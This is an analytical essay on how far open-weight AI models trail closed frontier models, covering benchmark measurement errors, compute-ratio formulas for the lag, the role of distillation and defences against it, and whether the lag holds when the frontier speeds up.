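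The released frontier can even move backwards. On June 12, 2026 the White House barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all users, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days later. The score gap between it and the closed models then on sale was smaller than it would have been if Fable 5 had still been available. The usual way of calculating the lag avoids this problem because it counts from the day a closed model first reached a level, even if that model was later withdrawn.

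Safeguards can have a similar effect on a model that is on sale. Mozilla notes that the Artificial Analysis scores for Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol describe them "as deployed systems with fallbacks". A fallback sends a request to another model, usually a weaker one, when a safeguard intervenes. If that happens during a test, the score understates what the closed model can do, and open-weight models look closer to it than they are. CAISI avoided this by testing closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

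### Work that benchmarks leave out

Developers train models on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and benchmarks are mostly made up of the same kind of task. But in much paid work, requests are vague, the relevant facts are scattered across a company's files, and a mistake may not show up for weeks. Closed developers probably have an advantage in this kind of work because they have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their models. Lambert suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on users' feedback. He also thinks closed models tend to be more reliable than open-weight models with similar scores.

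If so, the lag in useful work is longer than any benchmark shows. The evidence is thin. It comes mostly from the judgement of experienced users and from small trials, such as one in which open-weight models struggled with 11 tasks from Epoch AI's staff.

### Open-weight models that testers run badly

Testers use a closed model through its developer's service, which the developer has every reason to run well. To test an open-weight model, they must either set it up themselves or pay another company to host it. Hosts sometimes make mistakes that slightly lower the quality of the answers, and these mistakes are hard to detect. Owners of private tests often use outside hosts that promise not to keep the data, because they don't want to send secret questions to the model's developer. METR, WeirdML and Epoch AI's FrontierMath all do this. Faulty hosting would therefore lengthen the measured lag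 mainly on private tests, and could explain some of the difference in lag between private and public tests.

Faulty setup of the open model is unlikely to account for most of the measured lag. CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on its own cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked the installation by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. It still found the model eight months behind the frontier.

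A correctly installed model may still perform below its best. CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a short prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower, enough to move the model from nearly level with the best closed models to clearly behind them. AISI took no such measures in its cyber tests, but expects that this made only a slight difference.

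Open-weight models can also improve after testing. Anyone can train a downloaded model further or build better software around it, so the public may reach a given level of capability before the next official release. DeepSeek's own update to R1 took the model past an ECI score of 140, which the original had narrowly missed. A similar improvement by an outside group may never appear in an index, in which case the recorded lag will be too long. The size of this error is unknown and probably varies by skill, since a small group can afford to specialise a model but not to retrain it from scratch.

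Of these estimates, CAISI's are the least affected by poor hosting and by developers' choice of tests. They put V4 Pro about eight months behind and GLM-5.2, released less than two months later, about six. A general lag of six to eight months in mid-2026 is therefore more believable than Epoch AI's headline figure of four. Adding the time closed models were held back would make the lag longer.

### Luck, easy tests and release dates

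Several other errors can make the measured lag too short or too long. For example, lucky scores can favor either closed or open models, but on balance they probably lengthen the measured lag because testers try more closed models.

Tests that have become too easy can shrink the measured lag to almost nothing. On PUMaC, one of CAISI's mathematics tests, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one day before V4 Pro came out, so the lag on this test alone was at most a day. An easy test can also exaggerate the lag. OTIS AIME has 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so one wrong answer puts a model below 98%. If an analyst sets the threshold there, an open-weight model might miss it for months because of a single awkward question.

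Whether the open model's release date is its online launch or the release of its weights matters less. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro online on October 23, 2026 and promised the weights by November 4, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Using the launch date gives a lag of 52 days instead of 64. For Kimi K3, the planned interval was 11 days, based on dates from UK AISI and CAISI. The weights date is the right one for measuring preparation time, because until then Moonshot can still monitor its users or change its mind. The launch date better shows how quickly Moonshot caught up. Mixing the two could create a small false trend if developers start to wait longer before publishing weights.

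### Constant and growing errors

A constant measurement error changes the estimated lag but not the argument about speeding up the frontier. If the true lag is eight months and every measurement gives five, people have three months longer to prepare than they think. But if the true lag is fixed, a three-month speed-up at the frontier still brings open-weight models forward by three months.

An error that changes over time is more serious, because it can create a false trend or hide a real one. In the table below, the error is the number of months by which the measured lag is too short. Each cell gives the values at the start, after one year and after two years.

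| Case | True lag (months) | Error (months) | Measured lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag, constant error | 8, 8, 8 | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Fixed lag, growing error | 8, 8, 8 | 1, 3, 5 | 7, 5, 3 |
| Growing lag, growing error | 6, 8, 10 | 1, 3, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Fixed lag, error constant in points, frontier doubles its speed after one year | 8, 8, 8 | 3, 3, 1.5 | 5, 5, 6.5 |

If the true lag is fixed but measurements understate it by a growing amount, open-weight models seem to be catching up when they are not. If the true lag and the error grow by the same amount, the measured lag stays constant, just as it would if neither had changed. Suppose the frontier sped up and reached some capability nine months earlier, and this caused the true lag to grow from six months to ten. Open-weight models would then reach that capability five months earlier, but an analyst who saw the measured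 lag hold steady at five months would expect them to reach it nine months earlier.

This weakens one conclusion from the history of the lag, that growth of a quarter of a month every month, or almost seven months in all, seemed too fast to fit the general estimates. A growing error could have hidden some of that growth, but only about four months of it even if the whole difference between public and private tests had arisen since July 2024. The difference also doesn't seem to have changed much. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag followed a similar course on public and private tests, with a low point around DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and a rise afterwards. Training towards public tests is therefore unlikely to have hidden a large trend, though the two groups of benchmarks are too small to rule out a modest one.

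The delay before developers release a model is harder to dismiss. It was almost four months for o3 and about two for Mythos Preview, so it has not risen steadily, but by August Anthropic was also using an internal model it had no plans to release. If closed developers kept improving their models privately but released none of them, the released frontier would stand still. Open-weight models could then catch up with it while remaining as far behind the true frontier as before. Whether open-weight models would keep improving at the same rate depends partly on how much their developers learn from the closed models they can use.

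The last case in the table matters most for testing whether the lag depends on the frontier's speed. If training towards public tests adds four points to an open-weight model's score, it shortens the measured lag by three months when the frontier gains 16 points a year, but by only six weeks when the frontier gains 32. The measured lag then rises from 5 months to 6.5 after the speed-up, and the fixed-delay rule appears to fail although the true lag has not changed. Epoch AI's 5% rule produces a false increase in the same way, and using it with public tests would combine the two effects. Using the same private tests before and after the speed-up, with a strict comparison of scores, would remove most of this false increase.

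## Why open models follow at a distance

A lag of about six months could have several causes, and the argument about speeding up the frontier depends on which of them are at work. A faster frontier changes the delay if open-weight developers are late mainly because they have less computing power, but not if they are late mainly because each needs a few months to train a model.

### The steps from a closed model to an open-weight match

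A developer that wants to match a new closed model has to learn what the model does differently, experiment until it can reproduce the effect, train a full model, test it and release the weights. The table gives a rough length for each step and the likely effect of a faster frontier.

| Step | Rough length | If the frontier moves faster |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that something works | Days to weeks after a public launch | Starts sooner, takes as long |
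| Experimenting | Weeks to many months | Could take more or less time |
| Training | About three months for a full run | Takes as long only if the developer's computing power keeps pace |
| Testing | The developer decides | Takes as long, unless competition leads developers to cut it |
| Releasing the weights | 11 or 12 days for Moonshot's last two large models | Takes as long |

Rivals learn quickly from a public launch because it shows them which ideas work. When OpenAI announced o1, rivals learned that training a model to reason at length improves its performance. Anson Ho, in his April 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, compares this to the four-minute mile, since other laboratories put serious effort into something once one of them shows it is possible. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. This is secondhand, and Anthropic has far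 more computing power than most open-weight developers.

Experimenting can take much longer than the training run itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. Its training run took four weeks on 64 chips, so the team probably spent most of the seven months working out what to train.

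Ho uses three months as an illustrative length for a training run. At that length, a company that understood a closed model perfectly on the day it came out would still finish its own model three months later, and the leader would have moved on by then. The actual length of a run depends on how much computation the model needs and how many chips the company has. If frontier models need ten times as much computation each year and a follower's stock of chips stays the same, its runs will take longer or its models will fall short of the frontier.

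A developer can also avoid a full run by training an existing model further. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro online 14 weeks after K3.

Experimenting is the only step without a natural length. If the frontier moves faster, followers have more advances to copy each month, and with the same researchers and chips they would build up a backlog. But the AI tools that speed up research at the frontier may speed it up for followers too. Ho expects leaders to benefit more, because they can run more copies of better models on their own research. He thinks this could widen the gap within a few years even if nobody's share of computing power changes.

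Steps of fixed length produce a fixed delay only if a developer waits for the closed model before starting, and developers often start earlier. K3.1 Pro went online 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score, which leaves very little time to learn from Fable 5.1, experiment, train and test. Moonshot had almost certainly begun work on K3.1 Pro before Fable 5.1 came out. If Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 a month earlier, K3.1 Pro might well still have come out on the same date.

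### Three routes for a company with a tenth of the compute

According to Ho, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. He considers three ways companies with so much less could keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the poorer company more, because a method that doubles everyone's training efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

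Scarcity pushes companies to invent. DeepSeek developed a way for models to handle long texts with less memory and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computing power. Moonshot says K3's design makes training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Still, Ho doubts that poorer companies can out-invent richer ones. Testing whether a method works at large scale takes a lot of computing power, and some methods save more the larger the model is. Rich companies also pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of computing power, came up with the Transformer (the design behind modern language models) and with reasoning models.

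DeepSeek-R1 is the strongest evidence that copying helps a lab catch up. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train it, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. R1 came out 34 days after o1 and scored just below it, with perhaps a tenth of the computation. But a new kind of training takes unusually little compute to copy at first, because nobody has yet used much compute on it. Ideas also move in both directions between labs, through copying and through researchers who change employers. Ho cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by other firms in the same field added 2–3% to a firm's market value. He admits that the comparison is loose, but an effect of that size would not make up for having a tenth of the compute.

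Distillation is the last of the three, and Ho finds it the most convincing. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 worked examples, or about 4 billion tokens, and trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on them. The table gives percentage scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

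| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Distillation helps more on some tests than on others. The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its science knowledge, judging by GPQA Diamond, where guessing alone would earn about 25%. Ho estimates that distillation cut the pre-training computation needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond and a hundredfold or more on MATH. A company that cares about one narrow skill can therefore save far more computation than one that wants a generally capable model.

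The evidence is weaker for general ability. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in data. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. Ho tentatively guesses from examples like these that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it.

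He thinks distillation is not enough on its own, for two reasons. Closed developers can keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to chosen customers. A model that has to reason in many different settings also needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build the training exercises and pay for the training. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, agrees that distillation is "not a panacea" and expects that new restrictions on it will not decide how far behind open-weight models are. He is surprised that closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have.

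### From a compute ratio to a lag

Ho's account can be turned into a formula. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows g-fold every year, and followers always have 1/R of it. Followers are then where the leader was τ years ago, where τ is the time the leader took to grow R-fold:

g^τ = R, so τ = log R / log g

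With g = 10, a round number, followers with a tenth of the leader's effective compute are a year behind. If distillation makes their compute four times as effective, R falls from 10 to 2.5 and the lag to 4.8 months.

That is close to the measured lag, but it is only weak evidence for the account. Nobody has measured R, and "several times" covers a wide range. If distillation gives a factor of three, the lag is 6.3 months, while a factor of five makes it 3.6 months. The formula also fits some cases badly. With R = 10, it predicts that R1 would trail o1 by a year, but the actual lag was 34 days.

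More importantly, a faster frontier means a shorter lag, because log g is in the denominator. In the next table, the middle column of lags is for a frontier at its usual speed, g = 10. At half speed g is about 3.2, and at double speed it is 100, because the leader makes two tenfold gains a year. For the score gaps, each tenfold gain in effective compute is assumed to add 16 points, as in the worked example of a frontier that gains 16 points a year.

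| Leader's advantage R | Lag at half speed (months) | Lag at usual speed (months) | Lag at double speed (months) | Score gap at any speed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 12 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 16.8 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| 3.2 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 6.4 |

If the compute ratio is constant, open-weight models therefore stay the same number of points behind closed models (the fixed-score-gap rule), rather than the same amount of time behind (the fixed-delay rule).

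A speed-up has different effects under the two rules. In the row with R = 3.2, the lag is six months and the gap is 8 points, as before. If the frontier doubles its speed at month 0, closed models reach a capability 24 points above its starting level in month 9. Open-weight models are 8 points behind, so they reach that capability in month 12, when the frontier has risen 32 points. Without the speed-up they would have reached it in month 24. They therefore get there twelve months sooner, compared with nine under the fixed-delay rule, and the preparation time shrinks from six months to three.

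This result assumes that R stays constant, which depends on why the frontier sped up. If someone publishes a better algorithm or chips become cheaper for everyone, leaders and followers both benefit and R can stay the same. If the leaders speed up by buying more chips or using their own unreleased models to do research, R grows. Export controls on chips also push R up.

Suppose followers' effective compute grows h-fold a year while the leader's grows g-fold. For each year that passes, the lag grows by

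1 − log h / log g

years. If the leader goes from g = 10 to g = 100 and followers stay at h = 10, the lag grows by half a month every month, which cancels the whole speed-up for open-weight models. So the same compute account gives a gain of twelve months if followers share fully in whatever sped up the frontier, and no gain if they do not share in it at all.

A realistic lag probably has both a fixed part and a part that depends on compute. If followers need p years for the steps of fixed length and have 1/R of the effective compute that the leader had when they began, then

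τ = p + log R / log g

If the fixed part and the compute part of the lag are three months each, the total lag is six months. When the frontier doubles its speed, the fixed part stays at three months and the compute part halves, so the lag falls to four and a half months. The score gap rises from 8 points to 12. It would stay at 8 if the whole lag halved, and double to 16 if the lag didn't shrink at all.

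Distillation can affect both R and p in this formula. Ho treats it as a way for a follower to get more out of its compute, which lowers R. But a follower that distils also has to wait for the closed model to go on sale, collect its answers and train on them, so distillation is part of p too. The more followers rely on distillation, the stronger the argument about speeding up the frontier.

### How much do followers rely on distillation?

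American companies and officials say that Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation. In its July statement, Anthropic argued that distillation lets these developers build much better models than their chips would ordinarily allow, though not models equal to the best American ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

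Ho assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would put Alibaba's exchanges at 1.5 trillion tokens, hundreds of times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. The 10,000 figure is a guess, so the true total could be much lower.

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Anthropic. They called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said that it significantly shortens their development times. The advisory offers little evidence that outsiders can check, and some of its details can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after the original R1.

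The agencies also say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had made a similar accusation in July. Moonshot denied it. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, told reporters that K3's gains came from its original architecture, not from distilling existing models. 李 adds that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence.

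Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, wrote that Fable 5 came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days. The exchange appears in 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Anthropic had first put Fable 5 on sale on June 9, about five weeks before K3 came out, though it withdrew the model three days later. Five weeks is still too short for a full training run of the length Ho has in mind, but it is long enough to add some of Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training. Both sides may therefore be partly right, since Moonshot could have built most of K3 without Fable 5 and still have used it to finish the model.

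Closed developers tightened their defences in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the step-by-step working a model produces before answering.

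OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, begun by early July, to extract the same kind of material from its own models. The company linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence. In November, OpenAI reported that attempts to extract protected reasoning in its own tests succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). O’Shei also describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security work in which models trained on the exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries of it.

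Cutting the data by 90% or more may not reduce its value by as much. At Ho's rate, one percent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would still be about 15 billion tokens. Without the reasoning, though, they would be less useful than the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek took from R1. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective at first stop working once the follower trains its model further.

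The best natural test so far of whether Chinese models depend on distillation came after K3. For more than two months, Chinese developers released mostly small, fast models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released stronger ones. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, recalls that many people took this lull as proof that Chinese models had depended on distillation. Then, in late October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3.

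佘 sees K3.1 Pro as a direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese progress is all distillation, since Moonshot improved its model while the defences were up. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports a jump from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long tasks at a computer's command line, but only from 23% to 25% on a physics test and from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. This pattern fits 佘's reading, because a company would expect its own reinforcement learning to produce large gains in tasks that a model can practise and small ones in knowledge. Moonshot's remark about original architecture does not explain the gains, because Huang was talking about K3, and K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training.

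On the other reading, K3.1 Pro gained a good deal from closed models, and the defences came too late to prevent it. Moonshot was training K3.1 Pro between July and October. If OpenAI has identified the right people, people linked to Moonshot were collecting reasoning from OpenAI's models during the same period. Data collected before a defence is in place remains usable afterwards, and a small amount can make a model good enough for reinforcement learning to start to work. The agencies list software engineering among the skills that Moonshot distilled, and K3.1 Pro improved most in computer work of that kind.

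The timing makes both readings hard to establish. Defences put up over the summer are a poor explanation for a quiet period that began in late July, because a developer that loses access to closed models in August can still finish a model it has already begun. The quiet period was also not unusual, since no open-weight model set a record on the May 2026 version of the ECI between late July and December 2025 either. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 during the supposedly quiet period.

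The compute formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of actually losing distillation. If distillation had been quadrupling followers' effective compute and suddenly stopped, R would rise from 2.5 to 10. The lag would grow from about five months to twelve, and open-weight models would set no new records for about seven months while their developers' own growth made up the loss. Moonshot set a new record after about three months. Either the defences had not yet taken effect, or distillation multiplies the effective compute of a company as capable as Moonshot by less than four.

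Ho's middle position still seems the most reasonable. Distillation probably shortens the lag by some months, and by more in skills with short, checkable answers. But a company such as Moonshot can make large gains without a constant supply of new answers from closed models. Models that followers begin after the defences were introduced will provide better evidence. Lambert expects funding problems to show up in open-weight models three to nine months later. If a loss of data takes as long, the effect of the defences that Anthropic announced in October would appear between January and July 2027.

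## Does the lag hold when the frontier changes speed?

While the frontier advances steadily, at least three rules are equally consistent with a six-month lag. Open-weight models stay a fixed number of months behind closed models under the fixed-delay rule, and a fixed number of points behind under the fixed-score-gap rule. Under the independent-growth rule, they improve at their own pace, which happens to equal the frontier's. Only a change in the frontier's speed can distinguish between these rules.

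The earlier worked example shows how much they differ. The frontier gains 16 points a year until month 0, when it doubles its speed, and open-weight models start six months (8 points) behind. The last column gives the month in which open-weight models reach a capability 24 points above the frontier's starting level, which would be month 24 without the speed-up.

| Rule | Score gap at month 6 | Lag at month 6 | Score gap at month 12 | Lag at month 12 | Month of open-weight arrival |
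|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 16 | 6 | 16 | 6 | 15 |
| Fixed score gap | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| Independent growth | 16 | 6 | 24 | 9 | 24 |

Depending on the rule, the same speed-up gives the public the capability nine months early, twelve months early or no earlier. The fixed-delay and independent-growth rows are identical at month 6 because under both rules open-weight models improve at the old speed for the first six months. Telling these two rules apart therefore takes longer than one full lag after the frontier accelerates. A fixed score gap would show up sooner, since it halves the lag within three months.

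Real changes of speed are messier than this, but four episodes since 2023 come close enough to be worth comparing with the table.

### The faster rise since 2024

Epoch AI's September 2026 data show that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Closed models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the speedup was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early results and comparing how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines fit best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast. Those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

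The next table shows how long open-weight developers took to match some record-setting closed models, based on the September scores. The release dates are Epoch AI's, but the weights sometimes came out later, as with Kimi K3.

| Closed model | Release date | ECI | First open-weight model to match it | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 126.2 | Llama 3.1 405B | 497 |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 128.8 | Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
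| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 130.0 | Phi-4 | 175 |
| o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 | December 17, 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B (July version) | 220 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 | 243 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 | 217 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 158.6 | None by September 1, 2026 | At least 180 |

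By September 2026, open-weight developers had matched ten of the record-setting closed models released from o1-mini onwards, taking 203 days on average. The true average is probably a little longer, because three recent records were still unmatched. Matching GPT-4 had taken 497 days, so the lag was shorter when the frontier was moving faster.

A fixed score gap would have this effect. If the frontier speeds up from 6 points a year to 14 and the gap stays the same, a lag of 497 days shrinks to 213. This is close to 203 only by coincidence, because the gap changed. It was about 9 points at the end of July 2023 and 1 point a year later, and it averaged 8 points in early 2026.

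The speed of open-weight models seems at first to support independent growth. In the year to July 2024, the best open-weight score rose by 12 points, from Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2 to Llama 3.1 405B, while the frontier rose by less than 4. Over the next two years, the frontier gained about 16 points a year, four times its previous speed, while open-weight models gained 14 a year, only slightly faster than before. Scores from 2023 are too uncertain to put much weight on the exact figures.

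However, open-weight models probably improved for different reasons in the two periods. Until mid-2024, their developers were catching up with GPT-4, whose general approach other companies already understood. By July 2024 they had nearly caught up, and needed something new to keep improving at that speed. Closed developers, with far more computing power, gained only 6 points a year without reasoning training, so open-weight developers are unlikely to have gained 14 without it. OpenAI had shown them that reasoning training worked.

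### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models made the frontier jump as well as speed up, and a sudden jump is easier to trace than a change in speed. OpenAI's o1-mini, released the same day as o1-preview, scored 6.6 points above the previous closed record. DeepSeek-R1, released 130 days later, scored 6.6 points above the previous open-weight record, which DeepSeek-V3 had set less than a month before.

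The fixed-delay rule predicts this, since under that rule every jump at the frontier reappears in open-weight models at the same size, one lag later. Under a fixed score gap, open-weight models would have jumped at the same time as closed ones, but they gained only about 4 points between o1-mini and V3. Under independent growth, a similar jump four months later would be a coincidence. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, but Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that several laboratories followed o1 within months, which would require many such coincidences.

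The faster pace after the jump may be harder to copy. Open-weight developers took 220 days to match o1 and 286 to match o3, compared with 130 for o1-mini. Still, they did not fall steadily further behind. Even counting from R1, the least favorable starting point, open-weight models gained about 12 points a year up to Kimi K3, compared with 13 for the frontier.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can take much longer to match a rival's faster pace than to copy its method. The writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that the speed-up of 2024 was OpenAI's alone, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor of about two only in late 2025. Epoch AI's September scores support this. Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year between June 2024 and August 2025, and 23 a year between November 2025 and June 2026.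 Yet Ho had heard that Anthropic reproduced the basic method of reasoning models within about two weeks. If both accounts are right, Anthropic, one of the best-funded companies in the field, needed a year to turn a method it already understood into faster progress.

Premise three of the argument about speeding up the frontier may hold better for single advances than for a lasting change of pace. Followers can copy a method once somebody has demonstrated it, but a faster pace may also depend on chips, training exercises and staff, which take longer to acquire.

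### The cyber jump of April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 raised the cyber frontier well above its earlier trend in April 2026. At the time, open-weight models were about four to seven months behind in cybersecurity. On Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, Mythos Preview scored 8 points above GPT-5.4, which came out the month before. The general index takes about half a year to rise that much. If cyber scores normally rise at a similar rate, the frontier gained about five extra months of progress.

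The fixed-delay rule again fits best. Kimi K3 was still clearly behind the April models in July, but judging by the UK AI Security Institute's December results, Kimi K3.1 Pro had probably matched them within about seven months. Under independent growth, open-weight developers would have continued at their normal speed and needed about five extra months, for a lag of nine to twelve months. Under a fixed score gap, open-weight scores would have jumped almost at once.

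Another possible explanation is that Moonshot learned little from the April models. Cyber skill seems to be partly a by-product of programming skill. If any model that programs well enough makes a similar leap in hacking, Moonshot's models would have made that leap when they reached the same level of programming skill, even if no other lab's models had done so before. The cyber lag would then follow the general lag, and the April jump would not be an independent test of how followers respond to a faster frontier.

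### Did the frontier speed up again in 2026?

Developers pretrain a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning and other skills. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Until February 2026, loss fell by 0.022 a year on a logarithmic scale. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

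A sevenfold rise in the speed of the frontier would be an excellent test of the three rules, but loss is a poor measure of that speed. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss figures would have missed almost all of the 2024 speed-up.

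Loss figures may also exaggerate the speed-up in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described the company's new model, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. If gw is right, much of the sudden fall in loss is delayed progress, and loss will not keep falling as fast.

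The ECI shows no matching break. The frontier rose from 155.1 points in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year, much as before. No model then set a new record through September 1, by which time Epoch AI's trend line had passed 165. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's capability index shows no break either. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, which loss doesn't capture.

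Anthropic's models are better evidence of a recent acceleration. METR's graph of them, which includes unreleased models, shows a trend of 29 points a year on a version of the ECI. dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and thinks the data fit well with a large jump at the Mythos models, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one. Much of Anthropic's acceleration happened while it was behind OpenAI, so that part did not speed up the overall frontier. nostalgebraist similarly argues that two companies each doubled their speed once, at different times, but this did not double the frontier's speed twice. Anthropic took the lead on the ECI with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If it has kept up its pace, the frontier has been moving faster only since about that summer, which is also when Amodei says progress became drastically faster.

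In that case, if the lag is about six months, December is too early to distinguish a fixed delay from independent growth. Only a fixed score gap would have had a visible effect by now, by shortening the lag. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on release was a month shorter than Kimi K3's. But it was only a week shorter than Llama 3.1 405B's in 2024, so one short lag is weak evidence of a fixed score gap.

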